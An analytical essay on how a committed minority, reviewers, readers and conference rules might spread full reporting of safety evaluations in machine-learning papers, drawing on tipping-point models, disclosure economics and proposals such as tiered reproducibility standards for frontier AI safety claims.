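Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, divided each paper's credit equally among its authors and found that nearly all the growth in computer science papers came from growth in the number of authors. They also counted the people who posted computer science papers on arXiv, the site where most computer scientists post preprints. There were about 156,000 in 2021 and 309,000 in 2025. More than half of the 2021 authors posted nothing in 2025, and two-thirds of the 2025 authors were new since 2021.

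That turnover dilutes the committed share more than growth alone would. The table starts with a committed share of 25 per cent and varies the share of newcomers who are committed. It assumes that committed authors leave and return at the same rates as everyone else, and that the number of ICLR authors grew as fast as the number of papers.

| Newcomers who are committed | 40% growth a year, after two years | ICLR's growth, 2026 to 2027 | Computer science authors, 2021 to 2025 | Papers by those authors |
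|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 12% | 8% | 14% |
| 5% | 15% | 14% | 12% | 16% |
| 10% | 18% | 17% | 15% | 18% |
| 20% | 23% | 22% | 22% | 23% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The last column is higher than the one before it because newcomers write less. When each paper's credit is split among its authors, a newcomer in 2025 had about a third as much credit as someone active in both years. If authors respond to the papers they see rather than to how many people report, experienced reporters keep more of their influence than you would expect from their numbers.

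Many of these newcomers have done research before. Li, Niu and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the people who first posted a computer science paper between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere. Most of those from outside computer science came from engineering, medicine or the life sciences. Some of them will have registered clinical trials, and may find it odd that machine learning has no equivalent.

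Beginners may be easier to persuade than veterans because they remember fewer papers without safety sections. If the committed share is above the tipping threshold when they arrive, they should learn to report like everyone else. Dilution by beginners is most dangerous when the committed share is below the threshold or just above it, because the share can fall back before ordinary authors have responded.

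Supervisors probably have the most influence on what beginners learn. Authors whose first computer science paper had an established co-author were 19 percentage points more likely to publish again within three years than those who started in a team of beginners. That may be because able students find better supervisors, but either way, the newcomers who stay are disproportionately those who had somebody to learn from. A committed professor with several students could train many more committed researchers.

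Dilution affects reviewers as well. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) reports that ICLR listed 8,950 reviewers in 2024 and 18,325 in 2025. If a quarter of the 2024 reviewers had always asked for safety evaluations, and all of them had returned, they would have made up 12 per cent of the 2025 list.

Conferences have started to restrict newcomers for other reasons. For 2027, ICLR allows each author only one paper that has no author qualified to review. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation, this rule blocked 3.6 per cent of submissions, too few to slow the dilution much. A strict limit for everyone would affect reporting differently, because an author who could submit only two papers a year would have less reason to skip the safety evaluations to start a third.

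### When the evaluation is the new thing

Rewarding novelty can also encourage reporting, because a new safety evaluation is itself a publishable result, and a researcher who devises the first good test for a neglected danger can build a career on it. NeurIPS has a separate track for evaluations and datasets, and its 2026 call for papers also invites deeper analysis of existing methods that gives new insight into their limitations. Voss (2026), in *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails*, reports that NeurIPS now asks reviewers to judge novelty by the type of contribution an author selects, which allows for negative results.

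Full reporting consists largely of running other people's tests on one's own model, and the tenth group to run a test gets little credit for it. Rewards for novelty may even discourage such reporting, since a group gains more from inventing its own benchmark than from using one that would let readers compare its model with others.

Some numbers show how far novelty could carry the practice. Suppose full reporting costs an author two weeks' work and the penalty for silence rises in proportion to the share of colleagues who report, up to the equivalent of four weeks. Suppose too that the first person to report earns credit worth four weeks, and that this credit falls steadily to nothing once 40 per cent of the field reports. If ω is the share who report, an author's gain from reporting while ω is below 40 per cent is

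4(1 − ω/0.4) + 4ω − 2 = 2 − 6ω.

The gain from reporting is positive until a third of the field reports, so the practice spreads that far without any committed people and then stalls. Above 40 per cent the gain is 4ω − 2, which is positive only above the threshold c/p, or 50 per cent, the same as without the credit for novelty. A committed minority of 20 per cent wouldn't raise the total above a third, because volunteers would stop reporting as the credit for novelty shrank.

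A campaign's organizers could therefore mistake rapid early progress for a tipping point. Novelty would help for longer if each generation of models needed new tests, because new tests would keep earning researchers credit. But standard tests would still be worth repeating, and researchers would get little credit for repeating them.

### What AI tools change

AI tools could reduce the work of reporting by running standard tests, collecting the results and drafting the appendix. If c counted only this work and the tools cut it from four weeks to one, the threshold c/p would fall by three quarters, provided the penalty p stayed the same.

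Tools that speed up safety evaluations lower the threshold mainly if they speed up reporting more than research. If a paper takes 16 weeks and safety evaluations take four, reporting uses the time needed for a quarter of a paper. If the tools cut the paper to four weeks and the evaluations to one, that fraction stays the same, and an author who competes on the number of papers is no better off. The tools also don't make a bad result less embarrassing to report.

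Automated comments may also persuade authors to run more tests. Before ICML 2026, authors could get private comments on their papers from a Google tool. ICLR (2026) reported in *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* that 31 per cent of the authors with experimental results who answered a survey had run new experiments because of the tool's comments. People who liked the tool were probably more likely to answer, and the experiments needn't have concerned safety. Still, a conference could use such a tool to point out missing safety evaluations early enough for authors to run them before the deadline.

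Reviewers could not easily take on the extra work of checking safety reports. The first round of ICLR 2027 had produced 125,048 reviews by early November 2026, and spending one more hour per review to check a safety appendix would take 63 working years. Riehl, Marin and colleagues (2026), in *ARA*, built an AI agent that reads a paper and judges whether it contains enough detail for others to reproduce the work. It was right 61 per cent of the time on three sets of papers, which is too unreliable to decide whether a paper is accepted but might help a reviewer know where to look. A similar tool could spot a safety section that omits the model version or sample size, but not a test that the author left out.

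*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes an experiment at ICML 2026 that randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on language models and others to a policy that allowed limited help from them. The choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. In a survey afterwards, 22.5 per cent of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model anyway, which weakens the comparison. It also suggests that reviewers may not follow an instruction about safety sections.

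The number of papers keeps growing, and AI makes it easier to produce something that looks like research. ICLR's chairs gave this as a reason for their limits on submissions, and Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?*, reports that arXiv has also capped the number of papers one person can submit. How much of the growth AI has caused is uncertain, and *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cautions that submission counts can't establish it. In Li, Niu and colleagues' data, the number of authors explains almost 99 per cent of the growth in computer science papers from 2022 to 2025, though AI may have helped some of those authors to start publishing.

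Even with no newcomers, the tools could reduce a committed minority's share of papers. Suppose ordinary authors use the time they save to write twice as many papers, while committed authors use it to run better evaluations and publish as many as before. If committed authors were a quarter of the field, they would then write only 14 per cent of its papers.

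## Does it matter whether the committed few are authors, reviewers or conference organisers?

A committed group that writes 14 per cent of a field's papers may review a far larger share, because each paper has several reviewers. A reviewer who insists on full reporting can directly penalise a paper that omits it, which an author cannot do by example alone. Conference organisers can apply a single rule to every paper. Reviewers and organisers still depend on authors to report honestly.

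### One reviewer in ten

Suppose 10 per cent of a conference's reviewers always object when authors release a model without a full safety report, and each paper has four reviewers. The chance that none of the four is committed is 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent, so 34 per cent of papers meet at least one objector. Here is the same calculation for other shares:

| Reviewers who insist | Papers that meet at least one | Papers that meet two or more |
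|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 1% |
| 10% | 34% | 5% |
| 25% | 68% | 26% |
| 50% | 94% | 69% |

These figures assume that the conference assigns each reviewer independently and at random. In practice it matches reviewers to papers by expertise, so people who care about safety mostly review papers about safety. If the committed reviewers all worked in one fifth of the field and made up half of the reviewers there, 94 per cent of the papers there would get at least one of them, and papers elsewhere would get none. Only 19 per cent of all papers would then have a committed reviewer, and they are probably the papers that need one least. With three reviewers per paper, which is about ICLR's average for 2027, the 34 per cent under random assignment also falls to 27.

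A reviewer's objection also has to lead authors to change something. Nishi and colleagues followed authors whose ICLR reviewers had flagged ethical concerns, and found that about half changed something relevant in a later version. At that rate, if 10 per cent of reviewers were committed, about 18 per cent of papers would change after an objection, though some of those would have changed anyway. If 10 per cent of authors were committed instead, only 10 per cent of papers would improve, but those papers would report everything.

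Whether authors respond depends mostly on how much an objection lowers a paper's chance of acceptance. Suppose it cuts that chance from 30 to 15 per cent, and acceptance is worth 20 weeks' work to the author. An objection then loses her the equivalent of three weeks. She meets an objector about a third of the time, so staying silent loses her one week on average, which is too little to justify spending four weeks on a full report. Even if *every* paper met one objector, her expected loss would be three weeks, still less than the time a full report takes.

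Committed reviewers could still lower the tipping threshold for other authors. Suppose the penalty from ordinary colleagues rises with the share of authors who report, up to the equivalent of eight weeks. Without committed reviewers, an author gains by reporting once 50 per cent of her colleagues do. The extra week's penalty from committed reviewers lowers that threshold to 37 per cent. If a quarter of reviewers insisted on reporting, it would fall to 24 per cent, and if the same people reported fully in their own papers, they would be enough to pass it. (The similarity to Centola's 25 per cent is a coincidence of the numbers chosen here.) If organisers told reviewers to ignore missing safety reports, the threshold would return to 50 per cent.

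Reviewers should be easier to recruit than authors, because a reviewer can demand a safety evaluation in one paragraph, while an author needs several weeks to report one. But authors may resent demands from anonymous people who do none of the work, and they can submit the paper elsewhere, where they have a 66 per cent chance of getting new reviewers who don't object. The psychologists who pledged to withhold reviews from papers without open data also relied on their leverage as reviewers.

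Area chairs weigh the reviews and recommend a decision. Usually one area chair handles each paper, so if 10 per cent of them insisted on full reporting, they would reach only 10 per cent of papers, but authors could hardly ignore them. Programme chairs write the instructions for everyone else, so a few of them could do more than a thousand committed reviewers, for as long as their successors kept any reporting rule they introduced. Programme chairs usually serve for a single conference, and NeurIPS dropped its compulsory impact statement after one year.

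### Recruiting the reluctant

In *The promise and the peril of using social influence*, Efferson, Vogt and Fehr argue that starting with the people who are easiest to persuade, as campaigns usually do, is probably the worst choice for a campaign that wants other people to follow. They modelled campaigns against female genital cutting, in which families have different thresholds for giving up the practice and the campaign persuades some of them to give it up unconditionally. If everyone approached agrees, approaching a random sample leads at least as many other families to follow as approaching the most willing, and often more, while approaching the most resistant does at least as well as approaching a random sample.

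An example with ten researchers, none of whom reports safety evaluations yet, shows why. Two will report once two colleagues do, another once three do, another once four do, and so on up to eight. The last two will report only once all nine others do. A campaign can persuade two of the ten to report whatever the others do. If it picks the two most willing, nobody follows, because the next researcher is waiting for three. If it picks the two most reluctant, the two most willing follow, then two more, and eventually all ten report. If it picks two at random, between seven and eight end up reporting on average.

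A campaign that recruits the most willing researchers into its committed minority has fewer easy followers left to win over, since those researchers would have followed almost anyone. A committed minority of volunteers has this weakness from the start, because volunteers are mostly the more willing researchers. Centola's experiment avoided the problem because the experimenters planted the committed players instead of recruiting them from the ordinary players.

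People who are reluctant to change are also reluctant to join a campaign for change. Efferson and colleagues cite a field experiment in 122 Sudanese communities, where the participants most in favour of female genital cutting were the least likely to respond. When the researchers included this pattern in their model, targeting resistant people lost much of its advantage, and often it hardly mattered whom the campaign approached.

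People's prior willingness had a much larger effect. In the threshold model in *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale*, a campaign to get people to switch off the lights in a public bathroom needs to convince slightly more than 10 per cent of a mostly willing population to reach the tipping point. A campaign to get people to avoid flights, which most people resist, may need to convince 90 per cent, and tipping would then bring in only the last 10. Weeks of safety testing seem closer to avoiding flights.

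Efferson and colleagues also simulated populations in which people mix mainly with those who think as they do. In these populations, a random sample was the most reliable target because it put some committed people in every cluster. A little clustering helped a campaign that reached only 10 per cent of the population, unless it targeted the most resistant people, because the new behaviour could take hold in one cluster before spreading. Stronger clustering tended to keep the behaviour in that cluster. For reporting, this favours recruiting a few respected people in each of many subfields, including ones such as computer vision that have little to do with safety, rather than signing up everybody at a safety workshop.

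### A badge of the safety community

Spreading the recruits across authors, reviewers and organisers also makes full reporting less likely to look like one group's custom. In *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, Ehret, Constantino and colleagues used an online experiment around the 2020 American presidential election to test how much this matters.

The researchers put about 800 people into groups of 12, each made up of all Democrats or all Republicans. In every round, players earned more if they made the same choice as a random partner. Once a group had settled on one of the two options, the researchers changed the payoffs for about half of its members so that the other option always paid those members more. Nobody would have lost money if the whole group had switched, and some would have gained.

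In groups choosing between the symbols @ and #, the new choice spread well beyond the players paid to switch, closing on average 69 per cent of the gap between the paid share and the whole group. With half the group paid, that corresponds to about 85 per cent of players making the new choice. Other groups chose between pictures of a triumphant Trump and a triumphant Biden. Each of these groups quickly settled on its own candidate, and the opponent's picture then did not spread beyond the paid share. Players kept mismatching and losing money, even though the pictures did not affect the payoffs.

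The experiment was an extreme test. Few researchers can feel as strongly about a safety appendix as committed partisans felt about the other side's candidate in November 2020. The groups also knew which side each picture represented, and it isn't clear that full reporting is associated with any side yet.

That could change, though. Navaie cites an ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, which describes AI safety as a close-knit community with its own jargon. Many of its members have roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and in longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. A researcher who dislikes those movements might avoid anything that seemed to signal support for them. The "Alignment Epistemic Rigor" badge that Navaie suggests for papers carries that risk.

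Rules can provoke the same reaction if they seem to come from outsiders. Efferson and colleagues describe how a council of local men banned female genital cutting in the Meru district of Kenya in 1956. Many people saw the council members as pawns of the colonial authorities. Over the next three years thousands of people defied the ban, and some girls cut one another with razor blades. Nothing in machine learning compares with this, but organisers who wanted a reporting rule would benefit from finding sponsors outside the safety community.

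Ehret and colleagues suggest weakening the link between a behaviour and an identity before promoting the behaviour. Their example is an advertisement from the Covid-19 pandemic in which CNN told viewers that a mask was not a political statement before asking them to wear one. They know of no evidence that it worked. An easy way to test the idea for safety-evaluation reporting would be to send authors the same template under one of two titles, chosen at random, such as "AI safety statement" and "Model evaluation details". If authors with no history of safety research completed the second more often, the safety label would be deterring some of them.

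### What readers make of silence

If Milgrom's argument about sceptical readers is right, those readers could, without joining any group, put pressure on authors who don't report safety evaluations. The economist Sanford Grossman developed the same idea in 1981, and an example with three authors shows how it works.

Suppose Eva, Farid and Grace have each tested a model and found failure rates of 10, 20 and 60 per cent. Readers know the three figures but not whose is whose. If all three authors stay silent, readers expect 30 per cent from each. Eva can do better by publishing her 10. Readers now expect 40 per cent from the other two, so Farid publishes his 20. Readers can then work out Grace's figure whether she publishes it or not, so all three results become known without a critical mass having to form first.

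The process can fail at the first step if reporting takes much effort. Suppose the effort is as bad for an author as adding 25 points to her failure rate. Eva gains only 20 points by publishing, so she doesn't publish, and neither do the others.

Authors who ran no tests also make it harder for readers to infer Grace's result from her silence. Suppose Eva and Farid have published, ten other authors tested nothing, and readers expect those ten authors' models to fail 30 per cent of the time. Readers who can't tell Grace from the ten will expect her model to fail about 33 per cent of the time instead of 60.

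Readers may also be too trusting of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which many receivers made this mistake when they got no repeated feedback. Senders withheld more when they expected receivers to treat silence more leniently, and on average their expectations were accurate.

A game with one sender and one receiver leaves out much of academic life, including rivals who might point out an omission. But it suggests something that committed people who are neither reviewers nor organisers could do. They could test the models whose authors reported nothing and publish the results every year, which would give readers the feedback they lack. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure recommends something similar for consumers, saying policymakers should help them "understand the sound of silence". If the unreported models turned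 out no worse than the others, readers would have no reason to be suspicious when authors report nothing, and campaigners would have to accept that.

Reviewers could help by asking every author whether they ran any safety evaluations that the paper leaves out. Truthful answers would distinguish Grace from authors who tested nothing. But some authors will not answer truthfully. When *The BMJ* asked researchers about their late-registered trials, most of those who replied wrongly said that they had registered in advance.

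### The case for a rule

A conference rule applies regardless of which reviewers an author gets or what readers infer when a paper omits safety evaluations. Medical journals used such a rule to get trials registered after appeals to conscience had failed. Navaie doubts that AI laboratories will adopt strict reporting voluntarily and proposes using conferences, funders and regulators to change the incentives.

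Conferences could make full documentation and independent checks a condition of acceptance for papers that make serious safety claims. Every author who wants to publish there would then have to do the extra work, so nobody would be at a disadvantage for doing it first. Funders could set aside 5 to 10 per cent of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims. Regulators could write research standards into the codes that accompany laws such as the EU AI Act, and governments could favour compliant suppliers when they buy software.

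These measures would reach different people. A doctoral student cares far more about a conference's rules than about government purchasing, while a company can avoid those rules by releasing a model without submitting a paper. The funders' money would pay for checking other people's claims, so it would help catch empty reports more than it would make full ones easier to write. Navaie doesn't expect regulation to come quickly enough and would begin with conferences and funders.

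Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, work out what a conference rule might look like. It would cover papers claiming that a highly capable model is safe enough, falls below some threshold of danger or has adequate safeguards. Authors would list each such claim, state exactly which version of the model they had tested and under what conditions, and choose one of three levels of disclosure:

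| Level | When it applies | What authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release adds no serious risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules and model version | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | Release would be risky, but confidential review is possible | Full material to a confidential panel, and a public summary | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not possible | A public explanation of why | Background only, not a case for releasing the model |

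In the first year, NeurIPS would only add five questions to its author checklist. In the second year, a panel of five to seven academics and government safety experts would examine confidential material for at most five papers. From the third year, accepted papers would carry a label showing their level, and organisers could reject a paper outright if its authors had asked for confidential treatment in bad faith.

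The proposal leaves a serious gap in reporting because it applies only to authors who say something about safety. Of the two university groups that submitted similar models to the same conference, the first tested whether its model would help somebody grow a pathogen. Any paper that reports such a test falls under the rule, so the rule would add to that group's work. The second group gave only a score on a public benchmark. As long as it drew no conclusion about whether its model was safe to release, it could answer "no" to the opening question and skip the other four.

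That makes reporting more burdensome on balance for an author without increasing the penalty for not reporting, which raises the tipping threshold. The extra paperwork is modest, since Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate several hours for a full list of claims, but authors might also have to prepare their prompts and code for release. The design makes sense for Vishwarupe and colleagues' aim, which is to stop weakly supported claims. A rule meant to produce full reporting would have to cover everyone who releases a capable model and require them to list the safety evaluations they ran, even if they ran none.

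Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that reproducibility for such claims was still optional. It is unclear whether any conference has since adopted rules like theirs. The deadline for NeurIPS 2026 papers was 6 May, so even a rule adopted quickly could not in practice have applied before the 2027 conference.

### Where rules come from

Somebody has to propose a rule and persuade the organisers to accept it. Vishwarupe and colleagues trace the 2019 NeurIPS reproducibility checklist to Joelle Pineau's keynote there the year before, and note that ICML, ICLR and ACL later adopted it. One advocate with a large audience may therefore have done more than hundreds of researchers who quietly set an example.

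But researchers had quietly been releasing more code before the checklist, so organisers could see that the practice was feasible and that authors who followed it did not suffer. Full safety reporting has fewer examples to copy. Vishwarupe and colleagues can point to STREAM for the format, and to the Association for Computing Machinery, a computer science society whose badges distinguish between materials that are public and materials that reviewers have examined. However, they had to invent their example of a confidential submission, using an imaginary model called Frontier-7B. A real submission from a committed group would be more persuasive and would show how long the work takes.

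A single conference might also hesitate to act first, because authors who dislike the rule can submit to ICML or ICLR instead, just as medical researchers took unregistered trials to other journals. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the legitimacy of peer review, and that a laboratory's unwillingness to meet even the confidential standard would itself be informative. This reply is more convincing for a company with one important claim to defend than for a student who needs any publication. Committed reviewers at the rival conferences could make going elsewhere less attractive.

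Students would also find it hardest to comply. Navaie warns that documentation and outside checks could favour large organisations, which already have computing power and staff, and recommends shared test software, computing credits and help with preparing materials. Without such support, a rule might get full reports from Google but drive small university groups out of safety testing.

### Keeping a rule from becoming a ritual

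Earlier mandates in machine learning produced many sections with little content, and Navaie expects authors to game this one too. The proposed defences include random audits of accepted papers, a lottery that selects some safety claims for independent testing, and digital fingerprints that reveal any change to the released files after publication. Anyone could report errors publicly. Authors who attacked their own models would have to state what kind of attacker they assumed and what counted as success, and authors with privileged access to a model would have to disclose that access.

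Audits deter cheating only if the punishment is severe enough to make up for how rarely they happen. Suppose an empty report saves an author four weeks' work, the conference audits one paper in 20, and its auditors always recognise an empty report. She still gains by cheating unless getting caught would harm her as much as losing 80 weeks' work. Retraction and a ban of a year or two might be that bad, but a request for revision isn't. Auditing one paper in five would reduce the required harm to 20 weeks' work.

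Most of these defences check what authors have submitted. They would miss an unfavourable test left out of the paper, because there would be no file to fingerprint and no claim to enter in the lottery. To address this, Navaie proposes that authors register their plans in advance and, for the highest-stakes claims, keep tamper-evident logs of the main research steps. This comes closest to a trial registry. It would catch an author who registered a test and then dropped the result, but not one who ran the test informally before registering anything.

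Expert review is the scarcest resource. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that their confidential panel would need 40 to 60 hours for each paper. If 1 per cent of the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026, or about 300, needed the panel, reviewing them would take 12,000 to 18,000 hours. They suggest sharing the work among government institutes and independent testing organisations, and letting a single reviewer handle confidential material that isn't hazardous. Most papers on smaller models would still get only the checking that ordinary reviewers had time for.

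### Results that should stay private

Some authors will have good reasons not to publish everything, but they can still report their methods and results, as Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) do in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. Working for MLCommons, a consortium that builds benchmarks, they tested eight openly available models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The models gave unsafe answers to 11 per cent of ordinary harmful requests and 19 per cent of jailbreaks. The team also disclose that they excluded one attack from the analysis because their scoring system couldn't handle it. They withhold the exact prompts, templates and code, but explain why and say that authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine the evidence.

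That meets the definition of full reporting, but it was easier for this team than for most because the models that failed belonged to other people. An author whose own result is embarrassing has a motive to call it dangerous.

Navaie would require a committee to approve each restriction, rather than leaving the decision to her. The committee would include at least one member with no connection to the study and one outside expert, and its members would sign the entry in Navaie's proposed public log of withheld material. If anyone objected, a second committee with at least half of its members new would review the case. A company or a large institute can manage this, but a student with a deadline in two weeks might take longer to find two qualified outsiders than she took to run the tests. A conference that wanted her to comply would need to provide the committee itself.

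Vishwarupe and colleagues discourage unnecessary secrecy by not letting authors who keep their evidence entirely to themselves use it to argue that a model is safe. This works well on authors who want to publicise a good result, but does nothing about those with a bad result, who never wanted to make that claim. To cover them, the rule would have to require a public entry for every restricted test, stating what danger it concerned and whether the model passed.
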